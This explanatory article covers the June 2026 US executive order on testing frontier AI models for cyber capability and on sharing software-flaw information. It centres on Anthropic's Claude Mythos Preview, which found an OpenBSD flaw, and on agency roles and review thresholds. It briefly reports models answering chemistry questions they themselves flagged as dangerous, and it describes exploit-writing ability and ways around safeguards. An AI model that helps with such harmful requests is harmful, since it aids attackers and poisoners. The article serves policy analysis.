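# Government mandates for testing frontier AI models and sharing cyber vulnerability information

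## Frontier models, software flaws and the agencies involved

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, governments have used executive orders and similar instruments to require their own agencies to test these models and share what they learn about security flaws. The main American instrument today is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (the June 2026 order), published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It binds federal agencies, but participation is voluntary for AI developers.

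The order relies on computer security ideas that long predate frontier models. The history of one operating system flaw illustrates most of them.

### The life of a flaw

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is an error in a program that an attacker can exploit. The code or input that takes advantage of it is called an exploit. OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for unusually tight security, contained a vulnerability for 27 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain how it got there and how their employer, Anthropic, found it.

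The flaw began with an improvement to how computers acknowledge data. Computers on the internet send each other data in numbered pieces, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. Under the original rules, it could acknowledge only the data before the first gap, so if one piece was lost, the sender might have to resend everything after it. A 1996 proposal let the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, and OpenBSD's programmers added the feature in 1998. Their code keeps a list of gaps. If one machine has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the other has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list has one entry, 11 to 14.

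The programmers made two mistakes. Their code checks that an acknowledged range ends within the data currently in transit, but not that it starts there. And if one acknowledgement both deletes the only gap on the list and calls for a new gap at the end, the code tries to write to an invalid memory address and the machine crashes. To trigger the crash, the start of the range must test as both at or below the start of the gap and above the highest byte acknowledged so far. That looked impossible, but the byte numbers are 32-bit integers, which wrap around to zero after reaching their maximum, and the code compares two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign. If an attacker places the start of the range about 2^31 away from the real data, both subtractions overflow and both conditions test as true. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could therefore crash it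 repeatedly.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to repair. This flaw was a zero-day until early 2026, when Anthropic's researchers used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search OpenBSD's code. They put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. To save effort, the researchers first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started with the highest-rated files. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would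 be.

The next step was coordinated disclosure, which means telling a software maker about a flaw privately so that the maker can repair it before it becomes public. At Anthropic, a second run of the model filters out trivial reports and human specialists check the most severe ones before the company writes to the program's maintainers, the people who look after it. The company has promised to publish the details no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after notifying them. For flaws still awaiting repair, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the report that doesn't reveal its contents but lets outsiders confirm later that the company had the finding when it claimed to.

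OpenBSD's maintainers have since issued a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. Until most owners do, the flaw is an N-day, known but not yet widely patched, and an attacker can often identify it by comparing the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can also turn N-days into working exploits, so owners who are slow to install patches have less time than they used to.

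### Weaknesses in the model, flaws in everything else

The error in this story was in OpenBSD, not in the AI model that found it. A model weakness, by contrast, is a fault in an AI model or its safeguards that lets someone misuse or hijack the model. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. An example of a model weakness is a form of words that reliably gets a model to write malware it would otherwise refuse to write.

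Governments also look for unsafe behaviour in frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example from chemistry. Scale AI, working with the US government's AI testing centre, wrote 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner, and put them to about 30 frontier models. When a model's output flagged a question as potentially dangerous, the model still answered it in most scenarios.

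Information about model weaknesses and software flaws has to go to different people. Only the developer can correct a model weakness, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. A flaw in OpenBSD has to be reported to OpenBSD's maintainers and then to everyone who runs the system, and Anthropic cannot fix it for them. If a model weakness leaks, people can abuse one company's product until that company changes it, whereas a leaked software flaw exposes every machine running the unpatched software, including those of people who have never used an AI model.

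Press accounts of the June 2026 order often confuse flaws in AI models with flaws in other software. The order told agencies to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", and Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, wrote that it would "identify and fix AI software vulnerabilities". The text in the Federal Register says "software vulnerabilities", without the "AI", and gives the clearinghouse the tasks of coordinating software scans, confirming flaws and distributing patches. The extra word would lead a reader to think that agencies are collecting faults in chatbots, when they are collecting faults in operating systems, browsers and hospital software. The clearinghouse's name also makes the mistake easy to make. A separate section of the order covers the testing of AI models, which measures how good a model is at hacking, not whether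 the model has faults.

The two overlap in one case, when a model is very good at finding software flaws. Its safeguards keep attackers from using that ability, and a weakness in those safeguards gives them access to it.

### One skill, two uses

Defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it, and the surest proof that it is real is a working demonstration. Attackers need both too. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. They say the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which also made the model better at writing patches. If that is right, a developer cannot prevent a model from learning to hack simply by not training it to.

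For a short while, finding flaws and exploiting them seemed to be separable skills. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which suited defenders. To test exploit-writing alone, the company gave the model flaws it had already found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, all of which Firefox's maker had repaired in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment and got part of the way in 29 more attempts. In another test, the researchers ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

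Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They cite the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defence. Defenders can also run a model over new code before release. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers may have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

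I think Anthropic's own results show that the analogy between Mythos Preview and fuzzers is weaker than it looks. A fuzzer produces a crash, which someone with rare skills must then turn into an attack. Mythos Preview can do that part too. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The shortage of skilled attackers gave defenders time when the tools were fuzzers, but it would matter much less if many people had such a model.

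### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, the company described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The company also said the model had combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

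These are claims by the company that sells the model, and outsiders could check few of them at the time because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was withholding the rest. Human contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, but the claim of "thousands" of severe flaws depends on the unreviewed reports being equally sound. A flaw's age also doesn't show how serious it is. Carlini and colleagues think the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a real attack. The best outside evidence is about the model's skill, not the number of flaws it found. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests, including simulated multi-step attacks, and found the model an improvement on earlier frontier models, according to OODA Loop's repost of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

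Anthropic decided against a general release of the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the model's ability to find complex flaws was less of a worry than its ability to turn them into components of an attack and combine these into a complete attack. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and intended Project Glasswing, its partner programme, to give defenders a head start.

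Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They may use it to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In return, it asked partners only to share information with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

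Anthropic opened the model to 150 more organisations on June 2, the day of the executive order, Business Standard reported. On October 6 it announced three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the tier that fits their work and get Anthropic's strongest models with fewer of the filters that block cyber requests. Glasswing's members are moving into a tier called Specialized Access.

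Anthropic chose these partners itself, although it was discussing the model with American officials at the time. The June 2026 order offers developers a similar arrangement in which the government helps choose the trusted partners, meaning organisations that receive a powerful model before its general release, usually to strengthen their own defences. One argument for involving the government is that a company such as Anthropic does not know what a rival's model has found, or whether a foreign intelligence service has been using the same flaw for years. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually take over the work.

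### Five agencies

No single American agency sees the whole picture either, and the June 2026 order divides the work among several.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most secret networks. It knows from its intelligence work how foreign states break into computers. Its director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to fall under the order.

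The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, oversees the security of civilian federal networks and can issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow. It is especially familiar with the defenders' circumstances, including what software federal offices run and how well a rural hospital or local water utility can keep up with fixes.

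CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and evaluates models under voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff have compared unreleased models from competing companies and know where safeguards fail.

The US Treasury is responsible for forming the clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. It contributes knowledge of the financial system, including which banks and payment networks would cause others to fail if they failed.

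The National Cyber Director, currently Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and the order gives him a consulting role in almost every major task. Because his office is meant to follow work across the agencies, he is the most likely of the five to know where their plans conflict.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning as the old one has in federal law. Researchers, however, have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out. An agency notice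 about "SI systems" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the renaming changes no statute and puts no duty on private companies, though officials have 60 days to propose a new legal definition to the President. Agencies need not revise older documents, so the June 2026 order still uses "AI".

The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and still had that name when the June 2026 order came out. NIST's own page now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

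## What the orders tell agencies to do, and with what legal force

An executive order is an instruction from the President to executive branch officials. The President can use one to direct the NSA to test a model or the Treasury to open an office, and officials must comply as long as the law already allows the work and Congress has funded it. An order alone cannot require a private company to do anything.

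### Where an order gets its force

The leading case on the President's power to issue orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court sided with them. The majority held that the power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. An order about AI models has to meet the same test, so a President needs a statute to force a developer to hand over its test results.

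Instructing agencies is easier because they already answer to the President, but much of the legal force still comes from statutes. CISA can issue binding operational directives because Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security that power in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. When President Trump told CISA in June 2026 to issue some, he was setting a deadline for using that existing power.

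Contracts extend the government's reach a little further, though a company can turn down the work if it dislikes the new terms. The first directive to follow the June 2026 order does not apply to federal contractors. But CISA told agencies to review their contracts and make sure that contractors who run federal systems can help them comply, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

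Orders are also easy to undo. A President can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, while repealing a statute takes another act of Congress.

### The instruments of 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 did bind companies, because it relied on a statute. The Defense Production Act lets the President steer industrial production for national defence and collect information from firms about it. Biden used that power to have the Commerce Department require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report the results of their red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. They did not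 have to pass these tests or get permission before releasing the model.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. No court decided whether the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote with goods like tanks and steel in mind, authorizes the government to require test reports on AI models.

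A companion document survived the revocation. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed on October 24, 2024, Biden divided the testing of frontier models among agencies:

- The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then, became the developers' main contact in government. It had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, harmful autonomous behaviour, and the ability to build further models with these capabilities.
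- The NSA had 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations.
- The Department of Energy had 120 days to seek a similar capability for nuclear and radiological risks. It then had to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

Every agency that tested a model had to send the Institute its results within 30 days of finishing, subject to secrecy rules, and the Institute had to report to the President at least once a year. These duties applied only to officials. The target of two models was "subject to private sector cooperation", so a developer could decline to cooperate without breaking any rule.

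On June 5, 2026, three days after signing the June 2026 order, Trump replaced that memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds it in section 3(f). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls the Biden memorandum outdated and accuses it of burdening the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The memorandum's testing duties had formally remained in force for more than sixteen months after Biden's executive order was revoked.

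The new memorandum mainly covers AI that soldiers and intelligence officers use. Two of its tasks concern testing, and both were due after 120 days, on October 3, 2026. The NSA and several departments must form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI, which may include joint red-team exercises and sharing threat intelligence. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence must also submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work, which White House officials review before any publication. The rule that agencies send their test results to one office no longer applies, and neither the new memorandum nor the June 2026 order has an equivalent in its public text, although the memorandum provides for a classified annex. CAISI still tests models under its agreements with developers, but no presidential instruction now entitles it to the NSA's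 findings.

Trump's own earlier instruments dealt with flaws in AI systems. Executive Order 14306 of June 6, 2025 mostly revised earlier cybersecurity orders, but one clause gave the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until November 1, 2025 to include AI software vulnerabilities in their existing procedures for other vulnerabilities. They also had to share indicators of compromise for AI systems, which are traces of a break-in, such as an internet address the intruder used, that other organisations can look for on their own machines.

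The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had less legal weight, since it was a list of recommended policies without deadlines. An official who ignored it would have had to answer to the White House but would not have disobeyed an order. The plan recommended that agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with private companies through the existing channels for ordinary software flaws. It also proposed a new centre, led by Homeland Security, to circulate threat information among operators of critical infrastructure.

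Both 2025 documents covered flaws in AI systems, including model weaknesses. Neither covered the problem that arose in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview found a large number of flaws in other developers' software. Most of the June 2026 order is about that problem.

### The June 2026 order, clause by clause

Section 1 of the order sets out a policy of working with private companies to harden information systems and rejects "overly burdensome regulation", but it assigns no tasks. The table lists the tasks in section 2, which covers the defence of government and critical infrastructure, and section 3, which covers frontier models. "Department of War" is a secondary name that Trump gave the Defense Department in September 2025. The deadlines come from *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff.

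| Section | Who must act | Duty | Deadline | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body | Give priority to the cyber defence of national security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons | July 2, 2026 | Not established |
| 2(b) | Department of War | Give priority to the cyber defence of its own systems | July 2, 2026 | Not established |
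| 2(c) | CISA | Issue binding operational directives and other guidance to defend civilian federal systems, expand AI-enabled defensive tools, and help agencies, local authorities and critical infrastructure get security tools | July 2, 2026 | First directive on June 10, 2026; tools and access not established |
| 2(d) | Treasury, consulting the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | July 2, 2026 | Gold Eagle launched on July 14, 2026 |
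| 2(e) | Office of Management and Budget | Determine whether existing grant programmes have money for applicants developing AI that detects flaws | July 2, 2026 | Not established |
| 2(f) | Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme | August 1, 2026 | Not established |
| 3 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and design a voluntary framework with developers | August 1, 2026 | Framework final by early August 2026, according to a White House official |

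An agency may have met its deadline even where the last column has no date, because some of these duties need not leave any public trace. For example, sections 2(a) and 2(b) require officials to "prioritize" cyber defence by "taking appropriate and expeditious action". Either a memo to staff or a large programme of repairs might satisfy that, and an outsider has no way to tell whether either happened. Under section 2(e), the budget office could meet its duty by reviewing the grant programmes and concluding that none has money to spare.

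CISA's part is easier to check. Eight days after the signing, it issued a directive setting deadlines for civilian agencies to repair software flaws, and said the directive reflected the order's priorities, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. That covers the first of the three purposes in section 2(c). On the other two, CISA has mainly offered a promise. The day after the signing, its acting director, Nick Andersen, told a conference that federal partners would get access to an AI platform before the end of the week, according to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026). Even if CISA kept that promise, it would not have reached the state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that section 2(c) also covers, because they are not federal partners.

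Gold Eagle launched twelve days after the deadline for the clearinghouse. The duty was to "form" the clearinghouse, so the Treasury may have set it up on paper earlier. Funding could be a bigger problem than the delay. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. It also found it unclear who would pay for the expanded services to states and local authorities.

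Section 3 directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design the arrangements for frontier models. They must act "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, and the Secretary of Commerce, who takes part through the head of NIST. This means the three agencies must ask for these officials' views but can go ahead without their agreement. Some press accounts blur this distinction. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, for instance, listed NIST alongside the NSA and CISA as a builder of the classified benchmark.

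Commerce's position is even weaker when the NSA's director decides whether a model passes the threshold for a covered frontier model. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA's director, along with others from the Department of War as appropriate, but he need not consult Commerce. CAISI, which is part of Commerce's NIST and has the longest record of testing unreleased models with their developers, therefore has no guaranteed say in the decision. Under Biden's 2024 memorandum, it led the government's unclassified testing. The change makes sense if hacking is the only risk at issue, because the NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does. It makes less sense for biological weapons or models that act on their own, which the 2024 memorandum covered but section 3 does not.

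Section 3(b) uses different verbs from the rest of the order. Agencies "shall" design a framework through which developers "would be able to" ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. Developers are not required to do any of these things.

Section 3(c) bars anyone from construing section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, in the National Law Review, describes the clause as an "explicit prohibition" on such requirements, which goes further than the wording, because the clause only prevents officials from citing section 3 as the source of a licensing power. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later President could sign a different order. Section 5(a) also preserves whatever authority agencies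 have under other laws, so a President could still use the Defense Production Act to try Biden's approach again.

In Section 4, Trump told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. The section sets no deadline. It also creates no new offence, since only Congress can do that.

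Section 5 consists of clauses that appear at the end of most executive orders. Under one of them, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court against the United States. If attackers break into a hospital through a flaw that Gold Eagle knew about and left at the bottom of its list, the hospital cannot sue the Treasury for failing to carry out section 2(d). Nor does a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model have a claim under section 3. The order leaves rights under other laws intact. Anthropic, for example, sued the Defense Department over a separate decision to label the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. The case was still open when the June 2026 order came out. Enforcing the order is up to the President, who can dismiss officials who ignore it, and Congress, which can question them and control their budgets.

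### How the draft changed

An early, unsigned draft of the order would have made it mandatory to vet AI models before release, according to reports cited by Tom's Hardware. Officials reportedly briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vetting plan in the spring. A mandate would have needed a basis in statute, but this second-hand account does not identify which statute the drafters meant to use.

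The plan was voluntary by late May. Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the final text as nearly identical to it. The White House invited the heads of AI companies to a signing, then abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed the order on June 2.

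*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The signed order adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, and it shortens the government's early access from a maximum of 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

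David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote on X that with 30 days, developers could fit the government's review alongside their other pre-release work and would not have to delay the release. He added that the lawyers had assured him these were calendar days. He also said that the framework would apply only to models that are a real step up in cyber capability, not to each new version, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). That last point is his own interpretation, since the text leaves the threshold to the NSA.

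Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, a law firm commentary, presents the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. But if the leaked draft is a fair guide, the opponents of regulation had won the larger argument before May 22, since the review was already voluntary and only its length was still in dispute.

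### Whether it should have been compulsory

Speed is a good argument for the voluntary approach. Nearly fifteen months after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Commerce still had no final rule on regular reporting by developers. Trump's officials finished their framework in about two months, as one of them confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, partly because a voluntary framework does not need the public comment that a binding rule usually requires. The faster process also left the public less able to scrutinise the framework, since the official gave no details of its contents, whereas anyone could read and criticise Commerce's proposed rule.

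A voluntary order is also hard to challenge in court, because a developer cannot claim that the President exceeded his powers by asking for something. To test a new model well, testers need access to it and also need the developer's engineers to explain how it works and what they have already tried. Engineers who cooperate willingly are likely to be more helpful than those whose lawyers have told them to answer only the questions they are asked.

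Companies may also agree to measures that an order could not have imposed. In the September accord, six companies agreed to bring in outside auditors, though no statute requires it. They have since set a deadline of the end of 2026 for hiring the auditors and want an independent oversight board to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Arnold & Porter adds that voluntary commitments like these can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Such commitments could then matter in a negligence case, although legal standards develop slowly and uncertainly this way.

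Because the review is voluntary, developers can decline it. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers do so, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A compulsory scheme could also have narrow criteria or short reviews, but only a voluntary one lets developers decide whether to be reviewed. The companies most likely to take part are those that already test carefully and want good relations with Washington. A developer that is in a hurry or expects an embarrassing result has more reason to refuse, and its model may be the one that most needs testing.

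The choice may also not be entirely free for a company that depends on the government. Lawyers writing in Mondaq think the administration intended voluntary participation to achieve much the same result as a mandatory regime. Trump's memorandum of June 5 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is to get the newest frontier models to national security staff without delay. Refusing an early test does not clearly breach that policy, but a company with large federal contracts may not want to take the risk. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' willingness to comply.

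Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could let officials punish companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reports. This risk is a reason not to give the government still more power through a licence, but it is equally a reason to have written rules. A licensing statute would normally set out criteria, require reasons for a refusal and let the company appeal. The June 2026 order has no criteria for choosing partners, and section 5 gives a company that loses out no claim under the order, so a developer under informal pressure could have less protection than a regulated one.

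The voluntary order was a sensible way to start work quickly with a handful of cooperative companies, and probably the only way available without a fight over the Defense Production Act or a new law. But it does little to ensure that the testing will continue. Biden's reporting requirement rested on a statute and still ended the day his successor took office. The 2026 framework could end the same way, or developers could stop sending their models. Making the tests a lasting duty for developers would take an act of Congress.

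## How the government decides which models to review

A developer that wants to take part in the review first has to find out whether its model qualifies. The June 2026 order covers this in two sentences of section 3(a), and officials have since published almost nothing about how they decide.

### Section 3(a), step by step

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA begin by building a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. This one measures only hacking skill. The agencies must also "maintain" the process, which Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's commentary, interprets as keeping it up to date as frontier models advance.

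The order next directs the agencies to "determine" the threshold, the level of skill at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The following sentence says the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. As worded in the Federal Register, that phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model is covered. Cooley reads it as the decision on a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the order, reads it as covering both. If the director only sets the threshold, the order names nobody to decide about individual models.

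Finally, the agencies share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't define what is appropriate, so a developer might receive detailed scores or only a yes or no. Hickok (2026) adds in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that even the people who built a model may not learn its results if they lack a security clearance.

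The process depends on developers approaching the government, because the NSA can't test an unreleased model it doesn't have. Developers can do this while a model is still "under development".

Section 3(a) doesn't distinguish between kinds of model, but in August the White House told leading developers that the programme would exclude models with publicly available weights, which anyone can download and alter, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. This is an odd gap for a security programme, because testing before release matters more for open models. A company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. The best defence of the exclusion is that open models have usually trailed closed ones, so defenders will usually have met the same skills in an earlier closed model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified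 Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the distinction will be harder to defend if open models catch up.

### Training compute or measured skill

Biden's 2023 order selected models by training compute, with a main threshold of 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token of training text. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, so it knows months ahead whether the order will apply.

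A compute threshold covers every very large model, regardless of what it turns out to be good at. This is useful when a model develops an ability it wasn't specifically trained for, as Anthropic says happened with Mythos Preview's hacking skill.

The compute threshold also covers large models that pose no particular danger and misses some smaller ones that do. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, lists three ways a model can stay below it. A developer can plan a training run to stay under the limit, better algorithms can produce the same ability from less compute, and further training after the main run can change what a model is able to do with little additional compute. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^25 operations on a general model and another 10^24 on teaching it to break into networks. The total is 9.1 × 10^25, so the company would not have to report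 the model even though it specializes in hacking. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25, which would cover this model along with many harmless ones.

A threshold based on measured skill would catch the specialist model whatever its size. But it would miss any ability that the benchmark doesn't measure or that the testers fail to draw out, since a low score may only mean that they gave the model poor tools or too little time. It would also come late, because developers can't be sure of the result until they have a model to test. By then they have spent most of the money and may have a launch date.

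De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the model will face review. The June 2026 order makes this harder than it needs to be, because its capability threshold is not published. A company can run its own hacking tests on half-trained versions and see where the scores are heading, but it can't compare them with the threshold. Companies that have already taken models through the process can guess the threshold much more easily than newcomers can.

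For an order about hacking, a model's measured hacking skill defines the government's concern better than the compute used to train it. Compute is still more useful as an early warning, and officials can use both.

### Where to put the pass mark

Officials might set a threshold for skill using a test like the one run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which built a simulated attack on a computer network that takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10.

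Suppose the rule covered any model that finished at least half of its attempts. The April version would escape and the May version would not. But ten attempts is a small sample, and a model can do better or worse than usual by luck. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical tool, gives the range of true success rates that fit an observed result reasonably well. If p is the observed share of successes, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are

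(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 out of 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 out of 10, it is (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%.

Both intervals contain 50%, so either version's true success rate could be on the other side of the line from its score. A model that really succeeds 30% of the time would still finish five or more of ten attempts in about 15% of such tests and be covered by mistake. One that really succeeds 60% of the time would finish fewer than five in about 17% of tests and be wrongly left out. The results also don't show whether the newer version is better. If the two were equally good and finished nine attempts between them, a gap at least this wide would appear about 37% of the time.

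More attempts would narrow the intervals. If each version had kept the same success rate over 100 attempts, the intervals would be about 22% to 40% and 50% to 69%, which don't overlap. But long attacks take time and computing power, and the government has at most 30 days.

A lower pass mark makes more sense because real attackers can try again. A model with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A rule covering any model that finished the attack at least once in ten attempts would have included both versions of Mythos Preview. It would still miss some dangerous models, because one that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts in 35% of tests. Officials could reduce that risk by counting the steps completed, which would distinguish a model that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 2.

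Whatever rule officials choose, some models will score close to the threshold, and someone will have to use judgement to decide whether to review them. The developers of those models would want to know the reasons for the decision.

### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline and declined to publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reported that the three companies also sent joint comments. They asked to keep comparing versions of a model (A/B testing) without government interference, and the White House agreed. Developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) sees this as favouring the established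 companies.

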